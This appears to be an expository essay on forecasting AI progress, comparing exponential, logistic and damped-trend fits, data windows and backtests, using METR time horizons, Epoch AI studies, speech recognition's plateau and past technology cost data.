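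OpenAI's speedup in late 2025, shown in the last column, is only weak evidence against nostalgebraist's objection. The figure covers just six and a half months, and the uncertainty in the two scores alone could move it by about 6 points a year in either direction. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July 2026 and scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. Extending the period to July lowers OpenAI's rate to about 15 points a year, which is hardly a second break, and Anthropic's to 19. Nostalgebraist's objection weakens the case for expecting a further acceleration just because the industry as a whole has had two, but it doesn't undermine METR's ratio, which compares Anthropic only with itself.

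### Explaining a break

None of these tests can identify the cause of a break. Within a few months around the 2024 break, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each answer, and train them to reason in writing. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. The cause of the TasteVal break is also unclear. Faster general progress can't fully explain it, because the compute multiplier's trend also steepens at GPT-5.2 when Jaffe and Sherburn plot it against ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before that model and every 4.6 after it.

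In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The people involved had said in interviews that the AI models of the time gave them little help. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview itself made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. It thought a doubling would require about ten times as much help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the same fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Both calculations start from the same survey, so most of the disagreement is about how much research depends on computing power.

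By November METR had reached a different conclusion about a later period. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because a gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

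The cause affects the forecast more than the exact ratio does. A discovery by human researchers may raise the level once, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

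## Deciding what follows a plateau or a slowdown

A test for a trend break can show that growth has slowed, but not what will happen next. Suppose a quantity doubled every year until it reached 100, then stayed there for two years. Four years from now, it will still be 100 if the plateau lasts, 1,600 if the old growth rate resumes from the present level, and 6,400 if the quantity also makes up for the two lost years.

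The curve could also fall. Airline passengers could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until Concorde retired in 2003, and no airline has offered such flights since. Or a new method could start a new curve, with a growth rate and a limit that the old data don't show.

### Exponential, logistic and damped-trend forecasts

The exponential curve is y = Ae^(bt), and it assumes that the growth rate b never changes. The logistic curve, the usual S-curve, has an upper limit K:

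y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when y reaches half of K. The yearly gain in y rises until t₀ and shrinks afterward.

Gardner and McKenzie proposed a third option, the damped trend, in 1985. It starts from the latest smoothed level L and the latest smoothed growth per period g, and shrinks the growth by a constant factor φ every period. The forecast for h periods ahead is

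L + g(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with φ = 0 it stays at the latest level. For values in between, it levels off at L + gφ/(1 − φ), so a φ of 0.8 allows four more periods' worth of growth in total, and a φ of 0.9 allows nine.

All three curves in the table start at 100 and initially double once a year. The damped trend uses logarithms, so it shrinks the number of doublings.

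| Years ahead | Exponential | Logistic (K = 1,000) | Damped trend (φ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 182 | 174 |
| 3 | 800 | 471 | 387 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 780 | 645 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 991 | 1,188 |

The forecasts are within 15% of each other for next year but differ by a factor of about 100 for ten years ahead. Damping suits a forecaster who expects some slowdown but doesn't know where growth will end. But it still implies a limit, and a dozen data points are rarely enough to estimate the damping parameter φ well. None of these curves can flatten and then rise again. Modeling that requires adding a second curve to the first or multiplying the two.

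### Why early data barely constrain the upper limit

Let E be the value that the quantity would have reached if its early exponential growth had never slowed. The logistic formula then becomes

y = E / (1 + E/K)

When the exponential E is a tenth of the limit K, the logistic curve is only 9% below it. At the inflection point, where E equals K, the logistic curve is still only one doubling behind. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 spans more than two doublings. With measurements that uncertain, growth could pass its inflection point before any single model fell clearly below the exponential trend.

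The limit is even harder to estimate. If E is 5 hours, a logistic curve with a limit of 50 hours is now at 4.5 hours, and one with a limit of 500 hours is at 4.95 hours. The curves differ by 9% today but will eventually differ tenfold. Doubling the limit, K, and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so a small error in the newest point can greatly change the fitted limit.

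Useful information about the limit therefore has to come from outside the curve. The blogger Scott Alexander gives two examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. An epidemic can't infect more people than are susceptible, so a forecaster who knows that number can estimate where the curve will end. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, and an engineer could have calculated that the last, the ramjet, would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h.

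### Technologies that stopped or paused

Past technologies give a rough idea of how long plateaus last. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 11 series of measurements, including the efficiency of steam power plants and the length of the longest bridge. It found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. AI Impacts identified both by eye, without a statistical test.

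One of the sharpest stops followed the invention of the laser. The greatest intensity of artificial light rose by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, then did not rise for 19 years. The land speed record stalled three times, for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970, and recovered each time. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not recovered by 1970, when the data end.

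AI Impacts lists possible causes of a slowdown but does not determine which applied in each case. A technology may reach a physical limit, or engineers may exhaust one basic design and have to wait for another. The larger system around the technology may limit its size. Cheap fuel makes an efficient tractor less valuable, regulation can block further gains, and research money can move elsewhere, as it did in the Second World War, when several of the series flattened.

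What is most likely to follow a plateau depends on its cause. If war took researchers away, the pause should end when they return, and the old design may then improve at its old rate. If the design can't be improved further, progress will stop until someone invents a different one, which could improve at any rate. If the technology has reached a physical limit, the plateau is permanent.

The 18 plateaus add up to about 370 years. At least three were still under way when the data ended, so at most 15 ended in new progress, a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, a plateau has about a one-in-three chance of ending within ten years. This is only a rough guide to AI. The collection has no plateau shorter than five years, so it doesn't cover lulls of a few months. Eight of the 11 series also come from an earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, which may have favoured technologies that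 recovered.

### Speech recognition after 2001

Speech recognition is a closer comparison, because its plateau ended when researchers adopted the kind of neural network behind today's AI. In *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner declared the field dead. According to his figures, computers' accuracy on ordinary conversation stopped improving in 2001, at 80%, while people reached up to 98%. His evidence was a chart from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests, and a 2006 check by Carnegie Mellon University researchers that found no change.

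Fortner wrote that more data and more computing power had made no difference to speech recognition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere. He concluded that guessing words from statistics was a dead end, and that without speech recognition the expected route to artificial intelligence was missing a step.

Fortner's chart was weaker evidence than it seemed. A reader of the economics blog EconLog (2010) pointed out that the series Fortner chose ended in 2002, so it could hardly show a plateau beginning in 2001. Another series of conversational tests on the same NIST chart continued to 2004 and was still improving. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the agency's last test of telephone conversations in autumn 2004, after which it switched to recordings of meetings. NIST therefore did not run the official test for most of the nine years that Fortner described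 as flat.

The real plateau came later and at a higher accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) puts the plateau at around 15% in the mid-2000s. The table shows results on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. The figures up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The test recordings changed over the years, so comparisons across the early rows are approximate.

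| Year | Developer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| Before 2015 | Several groups, with neural networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

Speech recognition errors fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. Progress sped up again when researchers replaced the part of the system that matches audio to speech sounds. Older systems used Gaussian mixtures, which describe each speech sound as a blend of bell curves. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used neural networks instead and cut the error rate on a set of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

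Fortner was right that the old method had stopped improving with larger inputs, but wrong to take this as a limit on what statistics could do with speech. Saon and colleagues recalled that their Gaussian models had gained nothing from distinguishing more than about 10,000 sound categories, whereas their neural networks worked best with 32,000. They named larger models and more data as the most obvious ingredients of their 8.0% result.

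The recovery did not bring the error rate back to its earlier trend. If errors had kept falling at their 1995 to 2000 pace, the rate in 2017 would have been about 1.3% instead of 5.1%. Even professional transcribers don't reach 1.3% on these recordings, so the old trend would have had to slow down.

The human error rate turned out to be disputed. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added the test recordings to Microsoft's ordinary transcription work without telling the transcribers. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9%, and Microsoft's system had 5.8%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

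*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with more careful transcribers, who listened to each recording several times before a senior colleague checked their work. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, against 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. The paper also reported that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, which made that test easier for machines. Microsoft's 5.1% in August 2017 matched the best transcriber on Switchboard only. In October, Awni Hannun argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that machines still failed in many situations that people handle easily.

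The parity claims were therefore too broad, but the plateau had clearly ended. IBM's researchers contributed to the recovery but underestimated its speed. In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected machines to match people within a decade. They assumed a human error rate of 4%, half their own system's. Halving the error rate would have taken about 8 years at the average pace since 1995, or about 12 at the average pace since 2004. Microsoft's system achieved almost three-quarters of that reduction in just over two years.

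### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

A careful reader in 2010 could have found out that the official tests had stopped in 2004 and the funding had ended. Both facts weakened the case for a technical limit, because progress usually slows when fewer people work on a problem. Human accuracy was also evidence against a limit. If people can understand almost every word of a phone call, the recording contains enough information to transcribe it with few errors, so a plateau at a 15% or 20% error rate can't be the limit of the task.

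It was harder to know that neural networks would be the method that worked. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) built on earlier successes in recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech. A specialist who followed that earlier work could have seen its promise. But many methods do well on small problems and fail on large ones, and the large improvement in recognising speech in phone calls came only in 2011.

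The rate of 4% a year from AI Impacts' collection would have given the plateau an 18% chance of ending within five years. Someone who knew about the phone results should have estimated a higher chance. Fortner mistakenly treated the failure of one method as strong evidence against all the others, including those nobody had yet tried at full scale.

### The logistic fit to METR's time horizons

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published on 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

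Their curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average (the square root of the mean squared error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, an estimate of 10 minutes for a model with a 1-minute horizon has a squared error of 81, while an estimate of 165 minutes for a model with a 150-minute horizon has a squared error of 225, although the first estimate is ten times too high and the second is only 10% too high. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and very little on the years of exponential growth before them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to METR's curve and that all the errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

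The curve implied a limit below roughly four and a half hours. A logistic curve is at half its limit at the inflection point, and GPT-5, which came out two months after the inflection date, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had published a higher figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported it as 4 hours 49 minutes.

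Later measurements refuted the curve, which one noisy reading could not have done. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the paper, and now estimates its horizon at about 12 hours. It added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an interval that starts at 8.5 hours. METR measured both models on its newer tasks, which had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the curve's limit by the same percentage gives about 7 hours, which is still below the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval.

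Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁B(1 + γ₂R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is the ability of the underlying language model, R is the contribution of training it to reason at length, and the two γs are constants. Both B and R follow logistic curves, and R is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as growth from the underlying model was slowing.

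The researchers proved a general result for simplified models of this kind, in which several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. On a logarithmic plot, the slope is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet passed their inflection points. Growth slows a little each time a curve passes its inflection point, and it stops after the last one does. Exponential growth can continue at the same rate only if new methods arrive as fast as old ones stop improving. This is a reasonable description of speech recognition, where a new method arrived only after the old one had stalled.

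The two-component forecast is harder to refute than the single curve because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Earlier results, including the one for Mythos Preview, can't distinguish the two-component forecast from the exponential. The first good test is the November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks whose results are easy to check.

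The paper's three authors said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They partly succeeded. Two researchers can fit the same family of curves to data from nearly the same AI models and place the inflection point years apart, so a good fit is not enough to establish or rule out a plateau. But in this case the plateau forecast was the fragile one, and METR's exponential predicted too little growth, not too much.

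In his reply, Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too early. The World Energy Outlook is second because it forecast year after year that growth in solar power would level off, while the growth continued. United Nations projections of birth rates are third because they repeatedly showed declines ending when the declines went on. Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, and objects only to assuming that it will do so at the moment of the analysis.

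His examples are all trends that continued after forecasters expected them to stop, so they can't show how often that happens. AI Impacts found 18 cases in which progress did stop or slow sharply. He also treats the paper's curve as a prediction, although Ge and his coauthors offered it as a rival hypothesis. But it is fair of him to ask anyone who says that AI will level off before some point either to explain what will stop it or to use a default estimate for trends of unknown cause.

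### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

The default that Alexander suggests is Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years, it will continue for more than x further years only if the present falls within the first a/(a + x) of its whole life. The chance that it ends within x years is therefore

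1 − a/(a + x)

Alexander illustrates this with a geyser and a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of another eruption within the hour is 1 − 10/70, or 86%. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is practically zero.

Most people date the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it has lasted seven years. The rule gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two more years, and a median forecast that it lasts another seven. The forecast is very imprecise, with a 90% range for the remaining time of about four months to 133 years.

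The answer also depends on the start date, which brings back the problem of choosing a data window.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, breakthrough of deep learning | 14 | 12.5% | 14 years |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019, start of METR's series | 7 | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024, start of the faster growth | 2 | 50% | 2 years |

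The evidence for a break in 2024 favours the last row, but the rows give the chances of different events. The 50% is the chance that the fast pace since 2024 changes, after which AI could go on improving at the older rate. The 12.5% is the chance that a much longer run of progress ends. Both can be reasonable, so forecasters have to say which trend they mean before quoting a number.

A trend can also end by speeding up, as the one from 2019 to 2024 did. The 22% is therefore the chance of any lasting change, and the chance of a plateau must be lower. The 23 periods of progress in AI Impacts' collection total about 460 years and contain 18 stops, which gives about an 8% chance of a stop in any two years. This estimate assumes that old and young trends are equally likely to stop, while Lindy's law assumes that a trend becomes more durable with age. Neither assumption has much support for AI,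 which changes more in a year than bridge building does in a decade.

The rule also applies to plateaus. Fortner dates the start of the plateau in speech recognition to 2001, so it had lasted nine years by 2010, and the rule gives an 18% chance of recovery within two years. If we count instead from 2004, the year of the last official test on phone calls, the chance is 25%. After a plateau of only six months the chance is 80%, so a short plateau is a poor reason to forecast a long one.

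Forecasters who know what is causing a change in the trend should use that knowledge instead of the rule. The article *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer can raise that share from 2% to 50% only once, and after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. METR's study of Anthropic found no such slowdown by October 2026, but the prediction includes a cause and a date, so later data can prove it wrong.

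## Testing the choice on past data

Forecasters can test which data window works better without waiting for new results. They choose a past date, make a forecast from each window using only the data available then, and compare the forecasts with what happened next. This is called a backtest, and it has five steps.

1. Pick a date in the past and hide all later data.
2. Fit each candidate to what remains, for example one line through all the points and another through the last five years.
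3. Forecast a fixed time ahead, such as six months or ten years.
4. Reveal what happened and record the error, usually as a difference between logarithms.
5. Move the date forward and repeat until the data run out, then average the squared errors of each candidate.

An expanding window keeps all the earlier data in every new fit, while a rolling window drops the oldest point whenever a new one is added.

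METR's time horizon data are enough for only a very small backtest. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days from models since 2019 and about 90 days from 2024 models alone. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. The third row averages the two growth rates, which gives a doubling time of 126 days.

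| Data used | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 (9 months ahead) | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 (11 months ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Models from 2024 only | 8.2 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Average of the two growth rates | 4.5 hours | 6.7 hours |
| METR's estimate | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |

The long window gave the worst forecast for both models. The average came closest for Opus 4.5 and the short window for Opus 4.6, so the best method depends on whether the test ends in November 2025 or three months later. Noise could explain the difference, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, contains the forecasts from both the average and the short window.

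### Why thousands of forecasts can hold little evidence

Larger backtests reduce this problem less than their size suggests. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each forecast to five yearly changes, which allowed them to make 8,212 forecasts. A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so 20 years of data produce 105. Neighbouring forecasts share most of the years they are fitted to and most of the years they predict, so one unusual year affects dozens of them. The longest series, 79 years of US milk costs, supplies 2,701 forecasts, about a third of the total.

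Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference. To judge significance, they simulated many copies of the whole dataset, ran the same overlapping forecasts on each copy and compared the errors on the real data with those on the simulated data.

Overlap is especially misleading for choosing how much data to use, because long and short windows give nearly the same forecast while a trend holds and separate only after a break. In the earlier example, a series rises 0.3 a year for 20 years and then 0.1 a year for 10. Suppose each forecast looks five years ahead from the latest value. In year 15, forecasts from the full history and from the last five years are both exactly right. In year 20, both are too high by 1.0. By year 25, the five-year window is exact again, but the full history is still too high by 0.8. A backtest could count many such forecasts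 in favour of the short window, even though they all come from one break. If growth had dipped for five years and then recovered, the same backtest would have favoured the long window.

Revised data cause a different problem, because they give a backtest information that nobody had at the time. METR's new tasks made its trend steeper, so a backtest on the revised series uses a line that nobody could have drawn in 2025. The small backtest above partly has this flaw, because its starting value and outcomes come from the revised tasks, although its doubling times date from March 2025. The safest remedy is to rebuild the series as it stood at each past date, if the old versions still exist.

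Datasets also leave out failures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year in their data. This suited their aim of studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster looking at a young technology doesn't know which group it will end up in. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the remaining 53 and got similar results, but that check can't correct for dropping the 13, which were missing from every half.

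The period covered matters too. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals or metals, and the data for many of the chemicals come from a book published in 1972. Those data therefore end just before the 1973 oil shock, the kind of event that breaks a cost trend and makes old data misleading.

### Longer windows on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift μ and yearly shocks of variance σ². Their forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the last m years. Its error is

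error = τ(μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The future shocks contribute a variance of τσ². The estimate of μ has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Together they give

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, the error variance is σ²(10 + 100/5) = 30σ² with a window of m = 5 and σ²(10 + 100/20) = 15σ² with m = 20, so four times as much data halves it. No window can reduce it below 10σ², because that part comes from future shocks. For solar panels, σ is about 0.15, so the typical ten-year error is a factor of 2.3 with the short window, 1.8 with the long one, and would still be 1.6 with unlimited data.

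The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to be in the same direction, so they accumulate faster than independent ones. After allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond could match the size of the errors at horizons up to 20 years. They then compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the errors fell as the window grew. The errors kept falling up to windows of 35 changes, although only five technologies had records that long. At horizons beyond about 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

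The trends in these data sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make old data harmful, and the long window's advantage depends on this. Suppose μ changed by δ five years ago. A five-year window contains only new data, while three-quarters of a 20-year window is out of date, which shifts its ten-year forecast by 7.5δ. The long window reduces the variance by 15σ², so it is less accurate on average only when (7.5δ)² exceeds 15σ², which happens when δ is larger than about 0.52σ. This threshold is the same at every horizon, because the squared bias and the reduction in variance both grow with τ².

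Half a yearly shock is a large change in the rate of improvement for the technologies in this dataset. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year would have a σ of about 0.096, so its rate would have to change by about half before the five-year window did better. The AI break of 2024 was larger, with METR's doublings per year since 2024 more than twice the rate since 2019. The time horizon is also less erratic than most of these costs relative to its rate of improvement. The backtest therefore supports long windows for noisy series with steady drift, but gives little evidence against a short window for AI since 2024.

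### Comparing formulas

An earlier backtest, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared formulas instead of data windows. It tested six laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data, always fitting all the data up to the forecast date. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, and Goddard's law uses yearly production instead. The other three laws were combinations or variants of these.

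Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years, then cost falls at a constant rate of about 7% a year, as Moore's law predicts. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

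The economist William Nordhaus proposed a law in which cost falls with both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, so Nagy and colleagues removed it from their main comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the extra parameter had been fitted to noise. Among the remaining laws, the choice of formula mattered far less than the choice of technology, with differences between technologies about ten times as large as those between laws.

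The two studies also disagree about where a forecast should start. Nagy and colleagues start from the fitted line, which they say makes the errors more stable. Solar costs had risen in the last years of their data, so their solar forecast drops abruptly back to the trend in its first year. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and report better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

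### An AI backtest followed by a real test

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a backtest to choose among six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth.

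Fitting an S-curve directly from release date to benchmark score gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points on frontier models. Predicting a general capability score from the date and then converting it into a benchmark score cut the error to 8.2 points. The conversion step was also tested with capability scores recalculated from only the models available at each date, which avoids one way of leaking later information into the test. The actual forecasts used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes for the better of two answers, instead of the capability score because nearly all frontier models had a rating. With these ratings, the error was 9.5 points.

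They published forecasts for January 2026, so we can check the method on data that did not exist when they chose it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of 421 forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
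| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The error on SWE-bench Verified was smaller than in the backtest, and the error on Cybench was larger. The largest error was on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the expert level around December 2026 (95% interval: August 2025 to May 2033). Models passed it about a year earlier than expected, perhaps partly because the forecast used results from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise.

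The backtest gave little indication of these errors. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts extended almost a year ahead. Nearly all the models in the fit also predated reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning might make progress faster than they forecast. A backtest can measure how a method copes with changes that occurred during the test period, but not how it will cope with later ones.

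### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which found faster growth on ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index but not on WeirdML, is also the most thorough backtest of recent AI trends. Epoch AI prepared the data for each of these four measures in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a straight line between consecutive records.

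Epoch AI fitted eight curves to every version of the data.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise line | One line or two joined ones, whichever BIC prefers | At most one bend, found from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
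| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress itself speeds up exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a fixed date |

A single line fitted to ECI or to the logarithm of the time horizon implies ordinary exponential growth. The exponential curve in the table is much more extreme because it implies that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

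The first fit used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Each later fit added one observation. Epoch AI scored the forecasts on the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen six months as the main test beforehand. It also checked how fragile each ranking was by dropping single points or blocks of a tenth of the data. It counted any other curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best performers.

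The reasoning split did best overall on the three measures that showed faster growth, and the single line did best on WeirdML. Both results held in all four versions of the data. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This matters a great deal for long forecasts, because two straight lines and a hyperbola may be almost indistinguishable six months ahead, but the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, when the lines are still rising steadily.

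According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in their data was a reasoning model. Using the split to forecast the frontier therefore amounts to fitting a line only to models since autumn 2024. So on three of the four measures, a line fitted to a short window with a known reason for its start date beat a single line through the whole series.

The backtest covers a short period. June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three six-month periods that don't overlap, and the WeirdML data contains only two. There are also few frontier models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader on ECI since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A six-month forecast therefore covers about four record-setting models, and the next forecast in the backtest covers most of the same ones.

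The winning method also benefited from hindsight. Nobody fitting ECI in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, could have drawn a separate line for them or known that the distinction would matter. Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, when its importance was already known. The piecewise line is closer to what a forecaster could have used at the time, because the forecaster would have had to estimate the bend from the data, which requires several points after it. The scores also contain some hindsight, because Epoch AI used METR's revised time horizons and current ECI values, which later tests and models have influenced.

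None of the eight curves is an S-curve. Six can only stay straight or bend upward, so a slowdown could appear only as a flatter second line in the other two, the split and piecewise fits. The study is good evidence that faster growth described 2024 to early 2026 better than steady growth did, but it did not test for a coming plateau.

### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Some forecasts from early 2025 can now be checked against what happened, without any simulation. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups, as well as his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

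Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but often still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did well on METR's time horizon at 80% success, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters had expected 3 hours, which models reached in April 2026.

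He says his choice of trend was a big reason for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so his forecasts often landed halfway between, but the faster growth continued. He also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration and treated a rise in benchmark scores from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it was about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

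This is evidence for the short window, but it amounts to roughly one observation because the same few models produced the scores on FrontierMath, programming tests and METR's tasks. Forecasting halfway between the two trends was also not clearly a mistake. METR's two trends correspond to 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year. If both were equally likely to continue, a forecast of 3.0 would be off by 1.1 doublings after a year whichever continued, for an average squared error of 1.2. Picking one trend would be exactly right half the time and off by 2.2 doublings otherwise, for an average squared error of 2.4.

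The scoring date matters too. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, but it was too early to tell whether one was too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI revenue, $225 billion, may still turn out to be too high.

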